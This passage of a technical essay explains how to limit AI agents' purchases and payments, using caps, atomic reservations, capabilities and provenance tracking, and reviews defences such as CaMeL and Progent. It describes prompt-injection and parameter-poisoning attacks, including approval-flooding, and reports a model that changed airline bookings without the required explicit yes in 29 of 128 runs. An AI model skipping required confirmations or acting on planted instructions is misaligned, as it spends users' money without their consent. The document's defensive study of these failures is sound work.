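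It can also help to limit the number of calls. In *ActWithin*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved one alternative recipient for each payment but expects at most one change. Suppose only the payment of 12 should go to its alternative recipient. A cap on the total sent to alternative recipients must be at least 12 to allow this. But an attacker who controls the agent could then send the 12 to its original recipient and each payment of 4 to its alternative, misdirecting all 24 units. If the executor instead allows only one payment to an alternative recipient, the attacker can misdirect at most 16 units.

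The remaining 16 units are unavoidable unless the executor can find out in time which plan is current. The benefit of counting also depends on the payment amounts. In tests with larger batches, counting reduced the worst case by about 16% to 17% on one set of amounts and by 2.7% on another. It makes no difference when all the payments are equal.

AP2's mandates can include a maximum for each payment, a total budget and a maximum number of payments, but software may not enforce all of them. Farigate, which makes a gateway for agent payments, says in its documentation that it records the budget and the limit on repeat payments but doesn't yet enforce them. Spending limits also don't cover actions that cost nothing. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can gain new powers by opening a free account.

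### Two orders at the same moment

A running total can fail when an agent sends several calls at once. Suppose the bakery has $100 left for the day and the agent sends two orders of $60 each. The program handling the first order reads the $100 balance and approves the order. The program handling the second order also reads $100, because the first program hasn't yet recorded its spending. Both orders go through, and the bakery spends $120.

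The solution is to check the money and set it aside in one indivisible step, called an atomic reservation. In a database, one command can do both:

```sql
UPDATE budget
SET available = available - 60
WHERE day = '2026-12-05' AND available >= 60;
```

If two of these commands arrive together, the database makes the second wait for the first. The second then fails the condition because only $40 remains, so the database changes nothing and the executor refuses the order. AP2's budget rule doesn't mention this danger. Under that rule, the software compares the new total with the maximum and adds the amount after approval, so a developer who followed it literally could write the faulty version.

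Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced the fault with three agents that shared a budget for calls to a language model. The budget was 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and each call cost 23. When the agents checked the budget first and recorded their spending afterwards, all three calls went through in all 30 trials, for a total of 69 units per trial. With an atomic reservation, the agents stayed within the budget in every trial. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the fault occurs but not how often it occurs in practice.

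Reservations can prevent calls from running. Nobody knows the exact price of a model's reply in advance, so each agent had to reserve 31 units, and only one of the three calls could run. Across more than 5,000 calls, Khan's default method reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5 times. Even a generous estimate can be too low for models that bill for hidden reasoning. The bakery's task is easier because it knows the price of flour before it orders.

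Khan also tried dividing the budget among the agents beforehand. When three agents got 20 units each, none could make a call, although the combined 60 units would have covered two calls. When the total was 100 units, all three could make one.

Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overspending, from 21 open-source projects. Because Khan searched for such failures, the collection doesn't show how common they are, only that they recur in software by different developers. In a test with an agent stuck in a retry loop, five common setups that limited the number of steps or counted the cost only after each call exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. For a single agent, four lines of Python that reserved the money before each call were enough to prevent this.

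After the call, the executor replaces the reservation with the actual cost, or returns the money to the budget if the supplier refused the order. A timeout is harder to handle, because the supplier may have accepted the order before the connection failed. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) notes that online shops already reserve stock for an order and release it after a timeout. This is fine for goods that nobody has paid for, but releasing a payment reservation would free money that the bakery may have spent, so the executor should keep the reservation until the outcome is known. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes agent software that marks such an outcome as unknown and doesn't blindly repeat the call. An agent with this rule wouldn't have ordered the same two trays of eggs 30 times.

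### Rejecting, reducing or asking

When an order exceeds a limit, the executor can reject it, reduce it to the limit, or ask a person.

Reducing an excessive amount to the limit, which programmers call clamping, is usually a bad idea for purchases because it can hide a mistake, as enforcing a maximum during generation can. Clamping is safer when a smaller amount is still useful and the agent can see that it got less. For example, a search tool could return 100 results to an agent that asked for 10,000. Sikaroudi's library clamps the length of a model's reply to the tokens left in its budget, so the reply may end early but can't exceed the budget.

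Rejection is the best default for amounts that can't be right, such as fifty tonnes of flour for a small bakery. tianpan.co suggests that the error message repeat the value with its unit and interpretation (for example, that `amount_cents=4200` means $42.00) and name the likely confusion. The executor must still check later attempts against the running total, in case the model splits the order.

The executor should send large but possible orders to a person for approval. If 99% of refunds are under $200, tianpan.co suggests holding a $4,200 refund for approval instead of blocking it. The person needs to see the exact amount. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes an attack in which a merchant steers an agent into requesting permission for a payment of $50 to $80, with no restriction on the recipient. The user approves, and the merchant charges the full $80. The paper recommends that the approval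 screen show the exact maximum and state when the payment could go to anyone.

Software should decide when to ask for confirmation, because a model may skip the question when a user pressures it. Sikaroudi tested this with simulated airline customers who told the agent to stop asking and just make the change. Claude Haiku 5.5 was instructed to get an explicit yes first, but it changed bookings without one in 29 of 128 runs. This never happened when the software withheld the tools for changing a booking until the customer's latest message contained a yes. That result was in a sense guaranteed, because the software and the evaluation used the same test for a yes. The test was also crude and would have accepted "yes, but not that one". A confirmation button that shows the exact order would be better.

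### When a question is worth the interruption

The executor should ask when the expected loss from an error exceeds the cost of asking:

```
ask if  p × L > c
```

Here p is the probability that the order is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of asking, including any delay. Suppose 3 of the bakery's last 150 unusually large egg orders were mistakes, so p is 2%. Ordering 60 trays instead of two costs an extra $522, and the supplier doesn't take eggs back. The expected loss is 0.02 × $522 = $10.44, so the executor should ask if a question takes $2 worth of the owner's time. For an ordinary order with a 0.1% chance of a $20 error, the expected loss is only 2 cents, so the executor shouldn't ask.

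This assumes that the owner notices every error. If the owner notices only a fraction d of errors, asking is worthwhile when p × d × L exceeds c. In the egg example, d must be at least 19%. An owner who approves dozens of harmless orders a day may notice a smaller fraction than that, so unnecessary questions make the necessary ones less useful.

Loose limits, by contrast, let large errors through, because a limit catches only amounts that exceed it. If the limit is 250 kg and the intended order is 25 kg, the limit catches only errors of more than tenfold. Stripe's usual maximum charge is $999,999.99, which for an intended payment of $42 would stop only charges more than about 23,800 times the intended amount.

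Suppose the bakery places 30 legitimate flour orders a year above 100 kg, of which two exceed 250 kg. If the executor asks about orders above 100 kg instead of 250 kg, it asks 28 more questions a year, which cost $56. If flour costs $1 a kilogram, receiving 250 kg instead of 25 kg wastes up to $225. The lower limit therefore pays for itself if it prevents that mistake at least once every four years. The developer could also set a much higher limit, perhaps 1,000 kg, above which the executor rejects orders without asking.

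An upper limit doesn't catch amounts that are too small. If an agent refunds 42 cents instead of $42, the refund will pass every maximum, so the executor also needs to check refunds against a minimum or an expected amount.

### How stock markets limit orders

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010 and codified in the Code of Federal Regulations as *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed a preset total for a customer or for the broker itself. They must also reject orders that exceed limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. Brokers must keep these controls under their "direct and exclusive control" and review their effectiveness every year. For an agent, the equivalent would be limits that neither the model nor its tools can change.

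According to Mondaq, the trading firm Knight Capital paid $12 million in 2013 to settle charges that it had violated the market access rule. Firms can also have limits that work poorly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, reports firms that set limits too high for their business, fail to consider their separate control systems together, or have no procedure for ending temporary increases.

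Citigroup's London trading business shows how a whole series of checks can fail. On May 2, 2022, a trader there wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one field for the value and another for the number of units of a share index, each worth $7,684.40. The trader typed 58 million into the second field and created a basket worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, follows the order through the checks:

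| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Value on the order screen | The price was missing, so the software used −1 and showed −58 million |
| Warning for baskets above $100 million | The software couldn't calculate the value, and the trader could override the warning |
| Firm limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares for each stock | Stopped $248 billion |
| Final confirmation, showing $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" |
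| Checks in the trading system | Refused $7 billion and later suspended $163 billion |

The trader saw the number 58 million where they expected it and continued. The software had produced 711 warnings in one window, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader couldn't override 65 of them, according to the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), but could override all the others at once without reading them. The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order about 14 minutes later, and lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it a total of more than £61 million.

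The FCA concluded that a firm limit on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but its London desk had none. Eleven days after the error, the London desk added one of $4 billion and cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. The new basket limit would have stopped the $444 billion order, but it is 69 times what the trader meant to sell.

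Another control suspended trading in a stock after its price moved too far. The firm had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because of the pandemic and hadn't reviewed it since. A limit raised for a special occasion, such as a wedding order at the bakery, should therefore revert automatically.

The executor also needs a rule for missing data. FINRA recommends having a substitute, such as the previous day's closing price if the latest price is unavailable. If there is no substitute, the safe choice is to reject the order, because a placeholder such as −1 can make an enormous order look plausible.

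### Limits and the known incidents

With hindsight, it is easy to choose limits that would have prevented most of the known incidents with agents:

| Incident | Limit that would have helped |
|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde's gift of 52 million tokens | $500 for each transfer |
| The $50,000 retry loop | $500 for each task |
| The $6,531 bill for scanning DN42 | $50 a day, including future charges |
| 18,000 cups of water | 20 of any item in each order |
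| 72 unrequested eggs | None that a household would want |

The limit of $500 would have allowed Lobstar Wilde's intended gift of about $300 but stopped the actual transfer at any of the reported valuations, whether the mistake came from lost memory or a decimal error. In the retry loop, the agent would have reached $500 after about 150 calls, or roughly 36 seconds.

The DN42 case is more complicated because a rented machine keeps costing money after the call that started it. The executor would have had to reserve the price of running each machine for, say, 24 hours, or shut the machines down when the money ran out. A limit that counted only past spending could have approved all the duplicates before the first charges appeared.

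Four cartons of eggs is a normal purchase, and a quantity limit low enough to block it would also block many orders people want. The same is true of the five bags of rice that Diao and colleagues found in place of one five-pound bag. A check against the shopping list would have caught the egg error, and a cart that showed the total number of eggs might also have helped.

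## Checking that the agent may do this, to this object, up to this amount

An order for 50 kg of flour is below every limit in the bakery's executor, but the agent may not have been allowed to place it. The owner may have asked only for a price, or the supplier may be a company the agent just found in an email. The schema and the limits can't detect either problem because they don't record what the owner has allowed for this task.

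Many agents act through a service account, a login that belongs to software instead of a person. Suppose the bakery's account at the mill can place orders, cancel them, change the delivery address and request refunds. When a call arrives, the mill checks whether the account may perform the operation. The account almost always has permission, whether the call came from the owner's request or from a line someone planted in a price list.

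### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this problem and illustrated it with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to the files in its own directory so that it could keep statistics there. That directory also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the debugging output file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

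The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. It had two sources of authority, its own and the customer's, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

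Hardy's solution was the capability, which both identifies an object and authorizes its holder to use it. The customer would have passed the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer without a capability for the billing file couldn't have passed one. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) later proved in a formal model that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

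A language-model agent is especially prone to the confused deputy problem because it receives the owner's request and the supplier's price list as one stream of text, whereas Tymshare's compiler received the customer's file name as a separate input.

### Checking one order

Suppose the owner asks the agent to restock bread flour. The bakery's software creates this capability and stores it with the executor:

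```json
{
  "id": "perm-41c9",
  "task": "restock bread flour",
  "operation": "buy",
  "item": "bread flour",
  "supplier": "Northgate Mill",
  "max_kg": 50,
  "expires": "2026-12-05T18:00:00Z"
}
```

The agent receives only the ID. It can't change the terms, because the executor looks them up in its own copy. The call becomes shorter than before:

```json
{
  "name": "buy",
  "arguments": { "permission": "perm-41c9", "quantity_kg": 40 }
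}
```

The call has no field for the supplier because the capability already identifies one, just as Hardy's compiler would have needed no file name. A planted instruction to buy from someone else therefore cannot change the supplier in this call.

Suppose the agent has already bought 15 kg under this capability. The executor checks the new order as follows:

| Question | Capability | Order | Result |
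|---|---|---|---|
| Which user and task is it for? | The owner's flour task | The same | Pass |
| Does the task cover this operation? | Buy | Buy | Pass |
| Does it cover this item and supplier? | Bread flour, Northgate Mill | The same | Pass |
| Has the permission expired? | At 18:00 | 14:00 | Pass |
| How much of the amount remains? | 50 − 15 = 35 kg | 40 kg | Reject |

The order for 40 kg satisfies the schema and is far below the bakery's general limit of 250 kg, but it exceeds what the owner allowed for this task. To check the amount, the executor needs the running total and atomic reservation that are used to protect a budget.

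The executor shouldn't rely on the model to answer the first question. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a trusted gateway adds the user and session to each request after the model has written it. The design also gives the model random reference IDs in place of sensitive data. Each ID works for only one user and session and expires at a set time, so another session can't use a leaked ID. The bakery could restrict its capability IDs in the same way.

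This works only if the agent has no other way to order from the mill. If the agent also knows the mill's password, it can place an order without a capability. Ma and Schmid therefore let only the executor reach the services that carry out actions. They tested the design on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark that plants instructions meant to redirect agents doing banking, travel and office tasks. The attack success rate fell from 31.5% to 0.6%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%.

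### Narrowing a permission for a subtask

The purchasing agent needs broader authority than any single order does, because it buys several ingredients over the month. When it hands part of the work to another agent, or starts a new task itself, the bakery's software can derive a smaller capability from the larger one:

| Term | Purchasing agent | Flour subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Buy, cancel | Buy |
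| Items | Flour, sugar, eggs | Flour |
| Suppliers | Three approved companies | Northgate Mill |
| Flour | 250 kg | 50 kg |
| Expiry | December 31 | Today |

The model can request the terms, but ordinary code should calculate them:

```
items    = items the parent allows that the subtask also requests
amount   = the smaller of the parent's remaining amount and the request
expiry   = the earlier of the two dates
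approval = required if either the parent or the subtask requires it
```

If the model requests flour and a deck oven for a subtask, the subtask gets only the flour. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proves that, in such a scheme, the set of tools can't grow along a chain of delegated calls, and delegation can't remove a requirement for human approval.

Amounts need more care than lists. If the parent has 60 kg left and creates two subtasks with limits of 50 kg each, both satisfy the rule, but together they could order 100 kg. The executor has to either subtract each subtask's limit from the parent's remaining amount or count every order against both the subtask's limit and the parent's.

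*Intent Contracts* (2026) applies the rule to a coding agent. One model proposes a piece of work and its scope, which the software allows only to narrow a baseline that a person configured. A second model then writes the command. The second model's instructions describe the goal as the first model's claim about what should happen, "not an instruction from the user". Without that warning, an attacker who misled the first model could use the goal to give orders to the second.

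### Permissions that a model drafts

Someone has to write the permission for each task, and a person who did it by hand would lose much of the benefit of having an agent. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write it. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. One for the flour task might look like this:

```
allow buy when item == "bread flour"
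           and supplier == "Northgate Mill"
           and quantity_kg <= 50
```

A program that doesn't use a language model checks each call against the rules. It applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and it blocks any call that matches no rule.

The model writes the first policy from the user's request, before it has read anything an attacker could have altered. If the agent later learns of a reason to change the policy, such as the mill's minimum delivery size, the model proposes a new one. An SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all be true at once, then looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If no such call exists, the change is a narrowing and takes effect at once. Reducing a 50 kg maximum to 30 kg is a narrowing. Raising it to 60 kg would allow an order for 55 kg, so that change is an expansion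 and needs approval.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% and left task completion about the same. In that test, the software approved every policy expansion automatically, as a careless user might, so the 1.0% measures how well the model wrote policies, not how well the solver's warnings worked. The first policy alone, with no updates, reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the person had few to review.

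Progent's rules apply to one call at a time, so the bakery would still need to keep a running total. Rules that specify acceptable arguments resemble the permitted forms that ShellPlan uses for shell programs, except that the rules change with the task.

### Tracing where an argument came from

For some tasks, the owner can't specify the right value in advance. If the owner asks the agent to pay this month's invoice from the mill, the amount has to come from the invoice. An attacker who can alter the invoice can try to change the amount or the account number, and the call will still be the kind of payment the owner requested.

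CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), records the origin of every value. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a program for sending an email. A similar program for the invoice would be:

```python
invoice = get_latest_invoice("Northgate Mill")
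amount  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the total in [invoice]", Money)
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account in [invoice]", Account)
pay(amount=amount, account=account)
```

The system works in five steps:

1. A privileged model reads the owner's request and writes the program. It never sees the invoice.
2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the invoice.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the total and the account number.
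4. The interpreter records that both values came from the invoice.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter applies a policy to the values and their origins. It might allow an account that matches the bakery's records for the mill and ask the owner about any other.

An instruction in the invoice to order ten tonnes of flour has no effect, because the program has no step that places an order. The quarantined model can still return a false account number, so the policy in the last step has to catch it. The amount is harder to check because it is supposed to come from the invoice. The policy could compare it with the price of the flour that the bakery ordered.

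CaMeL has blocked nearly all attacks in tests on AgentDojo and its extensions, but it keeps agents from completing some ordinary tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that agents using CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks in an early result.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models, using teams of agents and no policies for the final step. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of industrial tasks, it lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

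In all of the remaining attacks, one agent put text from an untrusted source into its instructions to another, and the second agent's privileged model treated that text as a request from its user. The fix is to send instructions and data between agents separately and keep the record of where the data came from. With this change, no attacks succeeded, and task completion fell by another 3.2 points on average.

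Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, concentrate on attacks that leave the action alone and change only an argument, which they call parameter poisoning. Their defense, AuthorityFlow, starts from the idea that a source can be trustworthy for one purpose and not for another. The mill's price list may determine the price of flour, for example, but not the account that receives the money. Before the agent proposes a value, AuthorityFlow fixes which sources may determine which facts for the task. It then traces the value back through the facts behind it and applies this test:

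```
accept the value if, for every fact behind it,
    the evidence supports the fact, and
    every source of that evidence may determine the fact
```

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of 144 cases on top of AgentDojo, each with a clean version and an attacked one. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, the results were:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 90.3% |
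| AuthorityFlow | 9.0% | 82.6% |
| CaMeL with policies | 0.7% | 43.8% |

Attack success rose to 62.5% without the check on sources and to 28.5% without the check on evidence. AuthorityFlow uses a language model for these judgments, which probably explains why it misses more attacks than CaMeL. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, 24.3% of attacks succeeded. Blocking a poisoned call doesn't supply the right value, so the agent completed only 27.1% of its tasks under attack, or 58.3% with an added repair step. Wang and colleagues designed both the defense and the benchmark, so the 9.0% may not hold for other attacks.

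A simpler provenance check can also reduce false alarms. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), adding one to the payment rule reduced false alarms in harmless runs from 22.5% to 16.9%, but planted text that imitated a trusted record usually defeated the check. A check should therefore determine trust from the tool and field that supplied the text, as AuthorityFlow does, and ignore any claims the text contains about itself.

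### Binding approval to the exact call

When a call falls outside its permission, the executor can ask the owner. The answer is useful only if it applies to the call that runs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that several products ask for approval of a tool instead of a particular call. An owner who approves `buy` for an order of 50 kg of flour could also be approving an order for 500 kg.

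European payment rules already address this for people. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, explain that a payer's authentication code must apply to one amount and one payee. The payer has to see both, and changing either cancels the code. Kodathala and colleagues build the same property into a gateway for agents:

1. The gateway writes the call in canonical form and calculates a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes.
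2. It shows the owner a card with the details of the call. The card comes from the call itself, and the agent's own explanation appears separately, marked as untrusted.
3. The owner's phone signs the digest.
4. The gateway runs its stored copy of the call once. If the agent sends different arguments, the digest no longer matches and the gateway refuses them.

The gateway and executor also have to work from one parsed object, as in Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's shared parse.

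Common agent software often allows a call to change after it is approved. Of eight approval mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues could test for this, three tied the approval to the exact call, one did so partly, and four did not, so their arguments could change before the action ran. Running the stored copy of the approved call prevents this.

The source of the text on the card matters just as much. In one test, a compromised agent emailed a report to the user's boss and added a hidden copy for an attacker. All 15 language models acting as approvers accepted the email when they saw the agent's description of it but refused it when they saw the gateway's card. Across all tests, the card raised the share of attacks that the models caught from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless calls that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. None of the approvers were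 people, so the results don't show how carefully an owner would read the card.

*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) summarizes a similar proposal for coding agents, Weng's *What You Approve Is What Executes*. But an unchanged call can have a different effect if something it refers to has changed. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* examined 542 changes to software projects, and in 296 of them the object a person would have approved stayed the same while files behind it changed. If the bakery's agent asks to "send the standard weekly order", the owner's approval should cover the contents of that order, not just its name.

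Circumstances can also change before an approved call runs. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the complete call when it asks for approval and resumes from the saved copy. This keeps the arguments fixed, but the call could still pay a supplier that the owner has since blocked. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) prevents this by making an approval valid for one use and only while the relevant records stay the same, so blocking the supplier cancels the approval.

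An owner who buys flour every week won't want to approve each order. They can instead give permission in advance, for example through AP2's signed mandates, which set a maximum payment and a total budget. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway has a stricter version, in which only short free text and the amount can vary, and the amount has a cap. The permission also has a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an expiry. The recipient is always fixed, which would stop a merchant from obtaining approval for a payment to anyone, as in *Beyond the Mandate*.

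For coding agents, the software can also run a command on a snapshot of the system, as in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), and an approver sees the command's effects before deciding whether to keep them. This doesn't work for a flour order, because the bakery can't return the mill to an earlier state.

### What tight permissions cost

Permissions take a lot of work to write and maintain. The CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, acknowledges that users have to specify and update CaMeL's policies. Tallam and Miller expect an organization with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicate and inconsistent rules. The bakery's job is much easier because it has one main action and a handful of suppliers. A large company could reuse common rules, such as a ban on paying accounts outside its records, but someone would still have to maintain the exceptions.

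Having a model draft the rules saves work but introduces the model's errors. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that updating a policy from poisoned data can loosen it. The solver detects loosening by comparing each policy with the previous one, so it has nothing to compare the first policy with. The owner can provide a baseline by setting fixed limits, such as three approved suppliers and $500 a day, that no drafted policy can exceed. Progent supports permanent rules of this kind.

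Tight permissions also block useful work, as CaMeL's 43.8% result shows. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) predict that users will quickly switch off blanket restrictions that get in their way, which would remove the protection. Tallam and Miller suggest matching the checks to the risk. An agent could read a price list after a basic check, move a file after a quick confirmation, and send money only after a full check and approval. The loss of useful work should also shrink as models improve, if the trend Peters-Gill and colleagues found continues.

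Requiring more approvals is a poor substitute for choosing permissions well. A compromised agent that flooded a simulated human approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, despite limits on the number of requests.

Finally, a wrong value can be within the permission. If the bakery needs 25 kg of flour and the agent orders 50 kg, the capability still allows the supplier, operation, amount and date. Shi and colleagues say Progent can't stop attacks of this kind, such as one that steers an agent toward the attacker's product among several valid choices. Provenance doesn't help if the agent miscalculated from the right records. The capability does limit the loss, since at $1 a kilogram the agent can spend at most $50 under it.
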